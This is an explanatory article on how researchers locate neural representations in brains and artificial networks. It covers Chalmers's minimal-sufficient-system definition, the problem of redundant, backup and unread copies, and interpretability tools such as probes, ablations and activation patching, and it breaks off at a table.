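# Minimal sufficient systems as a criterion for locating neural representations, and the problem of redundancy

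## Representations, their contents and the parts of a network that carry them

A neural representation is a state inside a brain or an artificial neural network that stands for something, such as a colour, a place, the grammatical number of a noun, or the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Neuroscientists and computer scientists often try to locate such states by recording from cells or artificial units, damaging or altering some of them, and then naming the region, group of cells or component that carries the representation. To do this consistently, they need a rule for which parts count. One well-known rule, which the philosopher David Chalmers stated in 2000 for the neural basis of conscious experience, picks out a minimal system whose state is sufficient for the content. The rule runs into difficulty when a network carries the same content in several places at once.

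### Units, layers and the parts of a transformer

An artificial neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes the numbers that the previous layer puts out, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the last layer gives the right outputs, and nobody decides in advance what a unit in the middle will respond to. For any one input, the activations of a layer form a list of numbers, or a point in a space with one axis per unit. An activation's nearest counterpart in a brain is the firing rate of a neuron. Experimenters can read and overwrite every activation in an artificial network exactly, whereas stimulating or silencing nerve tissue often affects a whole region. Baker,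 Lange and colleagues (2026) discuss this limitation in *Use and usability*, a review of how different fields understand representation.

Many of the experiments on artificial networks concern the transformer, the design behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer adds something to it, first through a set of attention heads and then through a block of ordinary units that researchers call an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write the stream as a plain sum. Leaving out some rescaling, after three layers it is

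h₃ = h₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂ + A₃ + M₃

where h₀ encodes the token itself, each A is the combined output of one layer's heads and each M is the output of one MLP.

An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns weights to the tokens in view and adds a weighted mixture of their information to that token's stream. An MLP processes each token's stream separately. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), heads bring "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together in one token's stream, and an MLP then combines them into a representation of the bridge.

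Attention heads can depend on one another, as when a small transformer learns to predict C after the sequence A B C A B. An early head adds information about the previous token to each token's stream, so the stream at C contains "B came just before". At the second B, a later head gives most of its weight to the position with that information, which is the position of C, and raises the score of C as the next token. We can therefore locate the information "B came just before" by layer and token. Because the stream is a sum, a second head can add the same information again.

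### Content and vehicle

Philosophers distinguish a representation's content, which is what it represents, from its vehicle, which is the physical or computational state that does the representing. Suppose a language model must continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are", and one attention head gives clearly different outputs in the two cases. For "The manager", the content is "the subject is singular" and the vehicle is the head's output. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a direction among the activations and sometimes a property of the input. "This model has a feature for singular subjects" can therefore be a claim about what the model represents or about which part of it does so. Questions about where a representation is located are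 always about its vehicle, and one content may have many vehicles.

Something can carry information about a subject's number without representing it. If H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, measured in bits, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known, then X carries I(X, Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) bits of information about Y. By this measure smoke carries information about fire, and almost anything carries information about something. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) therefore adds three conditions. An internal state R of a system represents z if R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables behaviour towards z that holds up under small changes in the surroundings, and R has a causal role in the mechanism of that behaviour. Yetman proposes that the four conditions are jointly sufficient and leaves open whether each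 is necessary. In Yetman's example, a paper map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the type of ink at the printing works. Its owner uses the information about the streets to navigate but does nothing that depends on the ink, so the map represents only the streets.

Others are more permissive. Baker and colleagues sort existing usage into three levels, according to whether a state must merely carry information, must carry useful information in a format that later stages could exploit, or must have an effect downstream. They do not rank the levels, since each suits a different kind of research. But the choice of level matters a good deal for counting the vehicles of a content.

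### Local and distributed coding

The simplest vehicle would be a single unit. For a unit to represent the colour blue, according to Barez and colleagues, its activation would have to be large whenever the word "blue" appears and close to zero otherwise, and manipulating it would have to push the model's output towards or away from blue things. This scheme, in which one unit represents one content, is called local coding. Some units come close to it. Many others respond strongly to several contents that look unrelated to a human observer, so the activation of such a unit alone is not enough to tell which content is present.

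In distributed coding, a pattern across many units represents a content. Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that networks can learn codes of this kind. The pattern is often, though not always, a direction. The strength of the content is then calculated by multiplying each unit's activation by a fixed number and adding the products. For two units and the direction (0.6, 0.8), activations of 3 and 4 give 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so the content is strongly present. Activations of 4 and −3 give 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the content is absent even though the first unit is more active, because its strength depends on both units.

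A layer that represents contents as directions can also hold more contents than it has units, provided the directions are nearly at right angles and so interfere little. Researchers call this superposition. Barez and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about large language models rather than an established fact, partly because units can come to respond to several contents even when there are enough units for each content to have its own.

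Distributed coding is easy to confuse with redundancy because both involve many units in carrying one content. In the two-unit example, each unit holds only part of the answer, so losing either destroys it, whereas each part of a redundant code holds the whole answer. Real networks mix the two, and a direction that runs across thousands of units may survive the loss of quite a few.

### Probes, ablations and patches

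Three tools recur in the experiments. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as the number of the subject, from a network's activations. If it succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain that information. An ablation removes a part's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero, to show what the rest of the network does without it. In activation patching, researchers take a part's activation from one run and insert it into another. In an example from Mueller (2024), *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, they store one component's activation while the model runs on "The managers" and run the model again on "The manager" with the stored activation in place of the original. They then measure how far the scores move from "is" towards "are".

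A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe found, because later layers may never respond to it. Barez and colleagues warn that a network may also have been using ablated information even if its behaviour stays the same after the ablation, because another part of the network may have supplied that information instead.

### Three things called redundancy

Suppose that half the sentences a model receives have singular subjects and the other half have plural ones. Whether a subject is singular or plural is then one bit of information, and a head whose output always determines the answer carries that bit. Ten such heads together still carry only one bit about it, because once the output of any one is known, the other nine add no information. But measures of information do not show what the ten heads do in the network, and "redundancy" covers at least three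 different arrangements.

All ten heads may be in use at once. Each adds some support for "is" to the residual stream, and the output depends on the total. Ablating one head lowers the score of "is" a little, but it stays above that of "are". Philosophers of causation call an effect overdetermined when several causes are present and each would have been enough to produce it. Mueller argues that overdetermination leads interpretability researchers to miss real causes, because their methods test whether the effect would have failed to occur without a given component. If two heads are each sufficient, neither passes this test, although removing both would break the behaviour.

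*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that a 2019 study found 70 to 90 percent of the attention heads in BERT, an early language model, could be removed with little loss of performance. In another older experiment, researchers ablated each of the 48 heads of a six-layer transformer and scored its output with BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Only 17 of the ablations lowered the score substantially. A head may be dispensable because another head carries the same content or because it carried nothing the task required, so these figures are not a count of copies.

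A backup, by contrast, contributes little or nothing in a normal run and takes over only when the main part fails. The network needs no separate mechanism to detect the failure. The backup can sit in a later layer and receive the main part's output, which suppresses it. When an ablation removes that output, the backup's own contribution rises. Philosophers call the corresponding causal pattern preemption, because the main cause prevents a second one from producing the effect. Since a head that was idle at first may become indispensable as others are removed, researchers who prune heads step by step retest the remaining ones after each removal.

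The third arrangement is an unread copy, a part that carries the content but has no effect on anything later in the network. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found an example in a vision transformer that they had trained to count between one and ten black shapes in an image. Such a model keeps one vector for each small patch of the image and one extra vector, the classification token, from which it makes its prediction. In the last layers, a probe on a single patch containing an object recovered the total count with more than 90 percent accuracy. Yet replacing that patch's activation with the one from an image with a different count did not change the prediction, because the count had reached the patch too late to affect it. The reverse happened in the middle layers, where probes recovered the count only poorly from the object patches, but replacing the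 activation of one of them could change the answer from 1 to 2. They checked the pattern on 20 pairs of images, all with one trained model.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in language models. Researchers collected trials on which a model had picked the wrong answer from about 50 candidates, and trained a probe on the model's final layer. In one setting the probe identified the right answer 73.9 percent of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. The probe had an advantage over the model because it was trained specifically on these errors.

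A single ablation that has no effect is not enough to show that a copy is unread. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), in which every closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. A probe could recover the depth of nesting from the residual stream, with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Ablating the directions that the probe relied on did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, against 1.4 for a link chosen at random. Interventions inside the attention computation showed that the depth and distance directions do help to determine where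 the head attends, although the ablation had made depth look like an unread copy. Accuracy on the final answer was too coarse a measure to detect this.

Suppose that ten parts of a network each carry the content "the subject is singular". Which of them count as representations depends partly on the definition. If a representation only has to carry information in an accessible format, all ten qualify, including any that the rest of the network never uses. If it must also have a causal role, the unused ones don't qualify. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person judging the overall direction of a field of moving dots. Many cells carry information about the direction, but on the stricter definition only those that contribute to the judgement represent it.

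The stricter usage does not help if all ten parts contribute but any one of them would have been enough. We could say there are ten representations with the same content, or a single representation made up of ten parts, any nine of which could be removed without loss. We could also pick one part and call it the representation, but we would have no reason to prefer it to the others. A backup is even harder to classify, because whether it has a causal role depends on whether another part has already failed.

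## The minimal sufficient system in Chalmers's definition

Chalmers's rule picks out the part of the brain whose state goes with the content, regardless of that part's causal role. *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?* (Chalmers 2000) states the rule for neural correlates of consciousness, the parts of the brain whose activity accompanies experiences such as seeing a horizontal line or feeling pain. By then, researchers had proposed many candidates, including 40-hertz oscillations in the cortex, some nuclei in the thalamus, and certain cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. The programme of a 1998 conference defined a neural correlate as a "specific system in the brain whose activity correlates directly with states of conscious experience", and Chalmers asked what "correlates directly" should mean.

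### Necessary, sufficient, minimal

Chalmers thinks it is too strong to require that a neural state be both necessary and sufficient for an experience. Suppose that a brain contains two systems, M and N, and that a certain state of either one is sufficient for pain, but the two states do not always occur together. Neither state is necessary, since pain can occur without it, so the requirement would imply that neither M nor N is a neural correlate of pain. It seems more natural to say that both are.

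Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"*, adds that requiring necessity would settle by definition questions that experiments ought to settle, such as whether a silicon implant could take over from damaged tissue, or whether two populations of neurons in one brain could produce the same experience. Neurons die without any noticeable change in what we experience, presumably because enough others still perform the same function. Michel and Lau (2020), in *On the dangers of conflating strong and weak versions of a theory*, make a similar point with the biological term degeneracy, which means that different structures can perform the same function.

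If we require only sufficiency, however, the whole brain is a neural correlate of every experience its owner has. Fink imagines hearing the *Tristan* chord at the opera in Bayreuth. The listener's total brain state is sufficient for hearing the chord's note f, but also for seeing Isolde's red dress and feeling the uncomfortable seat, and that total state may never occur again. The same problem arises on a small scale, because if N is sufficient, so is N together with any neighbouring tissue.

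Chalmers therefore asks for a minimal sufficient system. N is one if

1. the state of N is sufficient for the experience, and
2. no proper part of N (no part smaller than N itself) has a state that is sufficient for it.

If N is a minimal sufficient system, adding an idle neighbour X gives a system, N + X, that is still sufficient (condition 1) but not minimal (condition 2), because its proper part N is already sufficient. The definition therefore excludes idle material.

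A sufficient system is minimal if it contains no smaller sufficient part. If M has a thousand cells and N has a million, both can therefore be minimal. Chalmers accepts this, because only experiments can show how many correlates an experience has. In *On the Logic of Measuring Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, Kleiner (2025) calls Chalmers's definition canonical and restates it with a partial order: S′ ≤ S if the region S′ lies inside S. If neither of two regions contains the other, they are not comparable, so each can be minimal. Kleiner also makes explicit that an experimenter has to choose which subsystems to consider, and how finely to describe their states, before asking which of them is minimal. The description can be as coarse as "active" or "inactive", or as fine as the firing rate of every neuron.

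Chalmers also argues that every conscious state must have at least one minimal sufficient system. He reasons that if experiences depend systematically on the brain, the whole brain is sufficient, and that if any system is sufficient, there must be a minimal one. This inference is sound for a brain with finitely many parts, because one can't keep finding smaller sufficient parts forever.

### The range of cases

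A state of N is sufficient for an experience if the experience always accompanies that state across some range of cases. A single case cannot show a correlation, so Chalmers has to say which cases count.

Chalmers rejects the requirement that the system be sufficient in all possible cases. Surgeons could in principle cut out the inferior temporal cortex and keep it active in a jar, and almost nobody thinks the corresponding experience would still occur. A system that was sufficient even in such cases would have to include a large part of the brain. Chalmers calls this larger system the total correlate and the part that researchers are looking for the core correlate. The rest of the total correlate consists of background conditions that the core needs to work. He adapted the terms from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, who distinguished the total realization of a mental state from its core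 realization.

Normal brains in normal environments are too narrow a range of cases for identifying the neural correlates of visual experience. Light from a scene affects the retina, then the primary visual cortex (V1) and then later areas, so every stage tracks what the person sees to some extent. It would be wrong to count the retina as a correlate just because it comes earlier in the same causal chain.

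Unusual inputs can separate the stages. In binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different image and the viewer sees them alternately, although neither changes. Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues trained monkeys to report which image they saw and recorded from single cells as they did so. According to the review in *Are There Neural Correlates of Consciousness?* (Noë and Thompson, 2004), about a third of the cells in V1, V2 and V4 changed their activity with the reported image. In the inferior temporal cortex and a neighbouring region, 90 percent of the recorded cells fired only before and during periods when the monkey reported seeing the cell's preferred image. Chalmers concludes that V1 is unlikely to be the neural correlate of consciousness and that the inferior temporal cortex remains a candidate.

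Direct stimulation of the brain can locate the correlate more precisely. If stimulating an area just after the inferior temporal cortex produced the experience without the usual activity in the inferior temporal cortex, the correlate would probably lie further along the pathway. Chalmers allows only limited, local stimulation, because massive stimulation could disable most of the brain, which would be like isolating the core system from the rest of the brain.

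Chalmers leaves lesions out of his definition, although neuroscientists often use them to locate functions. If a surgeon damages an area immediately downstream of the true correlate, the correlate may still be active, but its activity no longer reaches the rest of the brain, and the experience may well disappear. If this showed that the system had never been a correlate, the right lesion could rule out almost any candidate. Chalmers looks for a line between informative and misleading lesions but finds none. Both small and large lesions can destroy the correlation, and a core may depend on upstream, parallel or downstream areas. He concludes that the location of a correlate depends on the brain's architecture, which a lesion changes. Lesions can still provide indirect evidence about the intact brain.

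Chalmers defines a neural correlate of consciousness as a minimal neural system whose states map onto states of consciousness, so that each state of the system is sufficient, under conditions C, for the corresponding conscious state. For the contents of consciousness, the system must be representational, and representing a content in it must be sufficient for representing that content in consciousness. Conditions C require a normally functioning brain. They allow unusual inputs and limited stimulation but exclude lesions. Chalmers calls conditions C a reasonable first pass and regards the choice between definitions as partly a matter of terminology.

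Under conditions C, a sufficient system need not produce the experience on its own. The rest of the brain keeps working, and the state of N only has to guarantee which experience occurs. Fink sets a stronger requirement, the smallest activation that can bring about the experience "by itself". An unread copy could meet Chalmers's requirement but not Fink's, because it may always agree with the experience and yet could never produce it. To test whether one group of cells could produce the experience alone, an experimenter would have to remove the others, which Chalmers's conditions exclude.

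Owen and Guta (2019) distinguish three meanings of "sufficient" in *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness*. One thing is logically sufficient for another if denying the connection would be a contradiction, as being a bachelor is sufficient for being unmarried. It is metaphysically sufficient if the natures of the two things guarantee the connection. It is physically sufficient if the connection holds because of physical laws, as a temperature of zero degrees Celsius is sufficient for water to freeze.

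Owen and Guta choose the physical meaning. If neural states were logically sufficient for experiences, a scientist could in principle work out the experience from a description of the brain alone. The other two meanings also conflict with the possibility of zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to us but have no experiences. Physical sufficiency does not, since zombies could be conceivable even if the laws of nature rule them out. Chalmers had said in a note that the relevant possibilities are those compatible with the laws of nature, so Owen and Guta are spelling out his definition more than changing it. They warn that physical sufficiency is not causation, so their reading does not exclude an unread copy that the brain's wiring keeps correlated with the experience.

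### Redundant cells and the union

Chalmers discusses redundancy in one paragraph, as a technical problem for minimality. Many cells in a visual area may carry the same visual content, in which case various small groups of them will each correlate with the experience. The whole area will then not be a minimal sufficient system, because it has sufficient proper parts. The definition therefore counts each small group, but not the whole area, as a neural correlate.

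He replies that the problem arises only if the states of the small groups are "wholly correlated" with each other. If anything can break this correlation, he argues, it will also break their correlation with consciousness, and the whole area or some key part of it will turn out to be the true correlate. If nothing can, we could stipulate that the union of the groups is the correlate. He then rewords the definition so that a neural correlate is a minimal system whose state is sufficient for the conscious state and "is not wholly correlated with the state of any other system". He sets this complication aside for the rest of the paper.

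The argument about breaking the correlation works in some cases. Suppose that five groups of cells each carry either red or green, and that a person sees whichever colour most of the groups carry. In ordinary viewing the groups always agree, so each is sufficient. If an electrode makes one group carry green while the others carry red, the person still sees red, so that group is not sufficient over a range of cases that includes this one. If electrodes may change any number of groups, only all five together are sufficient, because any four can split evenly, and the colour seen then depends on the fifth. The minimal sufficient system is therefore the whole area, as Chalmers expected.

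But conditions C allow only limited stimulation. If electrodes can change just one group at a time, any three groups are enough to determine the colour, since at least two of them must indicate it correctly. Two groups are not enough, because they may indicate different colours. The area again contains many minimal sufficient systems and is not one itself.

The argument fails for the two systems that Chalmers used to reject necessity. M can be active while N is inactive, so their states are not wholly correlated, but each is still sufficient for pain. The lack of correlation matters only if the two systems contradict each other, as when one represents red and the other green. M and N can both be sufficient if inactivity in N represents nothing, but not if it represents the absence of pain. The union clause therefore leaves M and N as separate correlates. It does the same for a main component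 and a backup that is active only when the main one is not.

The reworded definition causes a different problem. Suppose the five groups always agree over some range of cases, and let U be their union. Group 1 does not qualify, because its state is wholly correlated with that of group 2. But the state of U is wholly correlated with that of group 1, since all of U carries red whenever group 1 does. If group 1 counts as another system, U does not qualify either, and the area contains no neural correlate. In any case, U is not minimal in the original sense, because group 1 is a sufficient proper part of it.

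We can repair the wording by counting only systems that do not overlap with a given system as "other" systems, and by calling a system minimal if none of its proper parts meets the whole condition. A correlate is then a sufficient system whose state is not wholly correlated with that of any system outside it, and which has no proper part that also meets these two conditions. Any set of one to four groups fails because its state is wholly correlated with that of the groups outside it. All five together pass, provided that nothing else in the brain is wholly correlated with them.

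That proviso is hard to meet. Over normal inputs alone, the union would include most of the visual pathway, and perhaps the retina. The wider range of cases removes V1, but a copy that nothing reads can remain. For example, a sixth group, Z, could carry whatever colour most of the other five carry and affect nothing. In ordinary viewing Z is always right, so it is sufficient and is in the union. Once the cases include giving Z alone the wrong colour, it is not sufficient by itself. But if electrodes can change only one group at a time, groups 1, 2 and Z together still determine the colour, and no two of them do. Z therefore belongs to a minimal sufficient system although it contributes nothing to what the person sees. It drops out only if conditions C allow electrodes to change three groups at once, which is enough to change the colour the person sees.

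Chalmers does not apply the union clause consistently. When he discusses lesions, he imagines two linked systems that no input or stimulation can separate. He says that one might accept both as equally good correlates, but under the union clause they would be a single correlate.

### The cost of giving up necessity

Fink's objections mostly concern what we lose when a correlate need not be necessary. An anaesthetist wants to know that a patient is not in pain. If a certain neural state is sufficient for pain and the patient's brain is not in it, the patient may still be in pain because of some other state. Similarly, Fink notes, someone who did not spit in the street may still have been fined for jaywalking. A complete list of the sufficient states would solve the problem, but we could know that the list was complete only if we knew what was necessary for pain. Redundancy makes undetected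 pain a practical risk, since one system may be inactive while another takes its place.

Fink objects that Chalmers's definition allows an experience to have many neural correlates, whereas scientists usually talk about *the* neural correlate. Chalmers could answer that the definition should not decide how many there are. Scientists may talk this way only because they expect to find one.

Fink also argues that the definition prevents crucial experiments, in which one result supports a theory and counts against its rival. Recurrent processing theory links consciousness to signals that return from later to earlier stages of processing. Integrated information theory links it to Φ, a measure of how much information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate. If each theory says only that its feature is sufficient, both can be true, because consciousness could arise in more than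 one way. But by Fink's own account, each theory also says that a system without its feature is unconscious. Those claims conflict whichever definition of a correlate we use, and experiments could in principle decide between them.

Another objection is that Chalmers defines a correlate as a system, and systems exist whatever state they are in. A person who has never tasted jackfruit may have a system with a state that would be sufficient for the taste. By the definition, this person has a neural correlate of an experience that never occurs, so having the correlate implies only a capacity for the experience. Fink notes that this is easily fixed by calling the state, rather than the system, the correlate. Chalmers does this himself elsewhere in the paper, where he defines the correlate of a single property, such as seeing a horizontal line, as a state of a system.

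Fink's alternative distinguishes individual neural events from types of event. An individual event has to be minimally sufficient for an individual experience, but it need not be necessary. All the events that correlate with one type of experience must share some feature, and by natural law an event without this feature is not a correlate of that type of experience. Doctors who knew the feature for pain could look for it and, if it was absent, conclude that the patient was not in pain.

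This does not solve the problem of redundancy within a single brain. Fink says that an experience of the colour oxblood at a particular moment has only one neural correlate, the minimal activation that was actually sufficient for it. If five groups of neurons each carried the colour at that moment and each was sufficient, five activations would fit that description.

### Do the contents have to match?

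For the contents of consciousness, Chalmers wants the content of the neural state to match the content of the experience, as well as the two reliably occurring together. If one arbitrary neural state went with seeing horizontal lines and another with seeing vertical lines, but neither represented lines, they would be correlates only in a much weaker sense and would not help us predict new cases. As a rough guide to a cell's content, he uses its receptive field, the kind of stimulus and the part of the visual field to which the cell responds.

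Noë and Thompson argue that the rivalry experiments show only that neural and perceptual contents agree, not that they are the same. A photograph of birds crossing a blue sky agrees with the sentence "several birds are flying across a blue sky", but the photograph also shows the exact shade of blue and the birds' positions. Similarly, a cell may signal a vertical line in its receptive field, while a person sees the line against a background and at some place relative to their own body.

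Noë and Thompson doubt that adding more cells would produce a match. Figure and background are not separate ingredients of an experience, and cells do not have a point of view from which something could be nearer or further away. Perception also takes time, as the perceiver moves their eyes and shifts their attention. They take this last point as a reason to doubt that any minimal neural system is sufficient for a perceptual experience.

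Chalmers had already replied to an earlier paper that Noë and Thompson wrote with Luiz Pessoa. He wrote that a neural representation of a checkerboard need not be laid out like a checkerboard, so a match of contents does not require a match of shapes. He also argued that some system must represent the contents of consciousness, at least at some level of abstraction, because we can report them and use them to control our behaviour. Noë and Thompson reply that "available for report" is ambiguous. It could mean that the contents are available to the person, which implies nothing about the contents of neural systems, or that they are available to some system inside the brain, which is an empirical claim that may be false.

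Their argument is stronger against identical contents than against sufficiency. The state of some cells might determine whether a person is seeing a vertical line even if it represents nothing about the background. Someone who only wants to locate the vehicle of one content needs cells whose state determines whether that content is present, not cells that reproduce the whole experience.

### Minimal sufficiency in practice

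Alternatives to minimal sufficiency are now under discussion. Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, list several, such as requiring that a neural correlate occur at the same time as the experience or follow systematically from a theory.

Klein, Hohwy and Bayne (2020), in *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, object that the usual experiments cannot show that anything is minimally sufficient. Researchers typically compare people seeing a face with people seeing a house, and find that a region called the fusiform face area is more active for faces. The comparison cancels out the activity that both experiences need. At most it shows that the region is sufficient for seeing a face in an awake person whose brain is otherwise intact.

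Chalmers's conditions C already include this restriction, but Klein and colleagues think that the distinction between core and background then becomes unclear. The background might merely cause the core to become active, but in that case an active core in a dish would produce an experience. Or it might work together with the core, as oxygen does with the striking of a match, and then its contribution is no less important than the core's. They suggest that the core is just the activity that differs from one content to another. Mckilliam (2024), in *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle*, adds that the fusiform face area can represent a face without the person being conscious of it, so treating everything else as background hides the question of what makes a represented content conscious. Mckilliam's criticism does not affect researchers who want to locate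 a content whether or not it is conscious.

*The correlation/constitution distinction problem* uses the game of Jenga to argue that minimally sufficient correlates should not be the ultimate target. Players remove blocks from a wooden tower for as long as it stays up. The removed blocks were part of the tower, even though it can stand without them. In the same way, a search for minimal sufficient systems may discard cells that were part of the basis of the experience. Mckilliam reaches the related conclusion that the prefrontal cortex may belong to the mechanism of consciousness without being strictly necessary for it.

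Klein and colleagues propose that scientists look for difference-makers instead of minimal sufficient systems. A region is a difference-maker for an experience if some intervention on it changes the experience. One objection is that this makes the search too easy, since a well-lit banana makes a difference to whether someone sees yellow. They reply that some difference-makers are much more informative than others. Many changes to a banana don't change the experienced colour, whereas activity in the visual area V4 is probably more tightly connected to it.

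Redundancy affects this proposal too, but in the opposite direction. In the five-group example, changing one or two groups does not change the colour the person sees, so no single group or pair is a difference-maker, but any three groups together are. Chalmers's original definition, by contrast, counts each single group as a correlate in ordinary viewing, where the groups always agree.

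## What the system has to be sufficient for

Chalmers's rule from 2000 relates the state of a neural system to a content of consciousness. A person can report seeing a horizontal line whether or not anyone is recording from their brain, so researchers can establish the content first and then look for the cells. They can't establish content independently in this way for an artificial network, so before they look for a minimal system sufficient for "the subject is singular" in a language model, they have to decide what it would take for the model to have that content.

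Researchers could require that a probe can recover the subject's grammatical number from the system's state, that the state makes the model write "is", or that later layers respond to the state as they do to a singular subject. The choice affects which parts of the model qualify. A probe may succeed on a copy of this information that the rest of the model doesn't use. The parts that determine the verb may include some that have nothing to do with number, such as those that register that a verb comes next. Theories of content, which philosophers developed mainly for human and animal minds, offer reasons for preferring one requirement to another.

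### Information and use

Chalmers (2025) writes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that many theories of content rely on an information principle, a use principle, or both. Under an information principle, a state represents what it correlates with in the relevant conditions, such as those in which an animal evolved or a network learned. For example, neurons that fire when an edge of a certain orientation is in view represent edges of that orientation. Under a use principle, a state's content depends on what the state brings about. If amplifying a pattern of activity makes a model talk about cats, that is some evidence that the pattern represents cats. Chalmers thinks information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that use handles those better but often leaves the content indeterminate.

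The principles correspond to different experimental tools. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that probes are relevant to representation if representing is a matter of carrying information. Causal tracing relies almost entirely on use. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted the activations for the tower's name so that the model no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations one place at a time. Apart from the last layer, certain activations in a middle layer did the most to restore the answer. By editing that layer, researchers could make the model place the tower in Rome. But Chalmers notes that the edited model still did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower". This suggests that activations sufficient for completing one sentence may not be sufficient for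 representing the fact.

Neither the information principle nor the use principle implies minimality, because adding idle units to a group does not change what the group correlates with or what it causes. A copy that nothing reads has content under the information principle but not under the use principle.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, combines information and use with the possibility of error. Her starting point is a network that performs a task, which she treats as a set of inputs together with a measure of how good the outputs are. She divides the network at some point, for example at the residual stream of one layer and one token, and collects the activation vectors there for all the inputs. This pattern of activations represents a property, such as the number of the subject, if

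1. it bears information about the property,
2. the network uses that information to perform the task, and
3. it is possible, at least in principle, for one of the vectors to misrepresent the property.

Harding regards these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. Her main aim is to turn them into experiments.

A probe tests whether activations carry information about a property. Its average error on new inputs, measured as cross-entropy in bits, is never smaller than the uncertainty that remains about the property once the activations are known. If the initial uncertainty is one bit and the probe's average error is 0.1 bits, the activations carry at least 0.9 bits of information about the property.

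To test whether a model uses a property, the experimenter alters a vector so that probes for the property become less certain while probes for other properties give nearly the same results. If the model uses the property, its output should get worse in a way that fits that property. If a model gave "is" 99 percent and "are" 1 percent, a shift to 50 percent each would be evidence that it had been using the subject's number, but a shift to 99 percent for "was" would not, because that changes the tense and not the number.

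The test for misrepresentation is whether correcting a suspected error in the representation improves the model's output. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone suggests this is because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, altering the vector until probes classify the word as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. By this test, a copy that the rest of the model never reads cannot misrepresent anything, even if it carries the wrong value, because correcting it never improves the output.

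Not everyone accepts the third criterion. Yetman leaves it out, arguing that representations explain success or failure only together with the way a system uses them. For example, someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Chalmers regards the possibility of error as a test that any theory of content should pass, not as part of what determines content.

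Harding's criteria do not require the vehicle to be minimal, so the vector can include idle units. She does prefer smaller probes, and if two of the same type are equally successful, she counts only the smaller one as a plausible stand-in for the way later layers read the information.

The criteria treat two copies that are both in use differently depending on where the experimenter divides the network. If both copies are in the same vector, one probe can succeed by reading the first and another by reading the second. Harding requires the ablation to make every successful, plausible probe less certain, so it has to remove both copies. The two copies then count as a single vehicle, much as they would under Chalmers's union clause, and that vehicle also includes any unread copy in the same vector. Nobody can test every probe, so Harding suggests training several, or training one while randomly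 setting some of its inputs to zero, which teaches it to find the information wherever it occurs.

If the copies are in separate heads and the experimenter tests one head at a time, the result depends on how the task measures success. Suppose each head raises the score of "is" by 3 relative to "are", and no other word is possible. The model gives "is" a probability of 99.8 percent with both heads working, 95.3 percent with one ablated, and 50 percent with both ablated. Each head passes the test for use if the measure is the probability of the right word, but neither passes if the measure is whether the right word comes out on top, because "is" remains the more probable word when either head is ablated alone.

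### The same/different task

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies the criteria to a task from animal psychology. A subject sees two pairs of items, such as two shapes and two faces, and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. Humans and chimpanzees succeed, but other primates and pigeons have not.

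A simple circuit can solve the task with two variables. B₁ is 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they don't, and B₂ does the same for the expressions on the faces. The circuit answers yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal. In normal operation, B₂ corresponds perfectly to whether the expressions match, so it carries that information, and the circuit uses the information because its answer depends on B₂. B₂ can also misrepresent, because if both faces are smiling and an experimenter forces B₂ to 0, its value is wrong and so is the circuit's answer. Geiger and colleagues conclude that B₂ represents whether the two expressions are the same.

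They suggest that a neural network that implements the circuit inherits its contents, and they build a small one by hand. If the inputs x₃ and x₄ are 1 for a smiling face and 0 for a frowning one, two units in the first hidden layer compare them:

u = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and v = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Both units are 0 if the faces match, and one of them is 1 if they don't. On this account, u and v together represent whether the faces match. The pair is also minimal, although the account does not require it. The unit u alone is not enough, because it is 0 both when the faces match and when only the second is smiling.

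Geiger and colleagues assign no variable of the circuit to the second hidden layer, but its four units, p, q, r and w, show why it matters what a system has to be sufficient for. Unit r is 1 if the shapes differ, w is 1 if the faces differ, p is 1 if only the shapes differ, and q is 1 if only the faces differ. The network calculates p + q − 0.99r − 0.99w and answers yes if the result is zero or less.

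| Shapes | Faces | p | q | r | w | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
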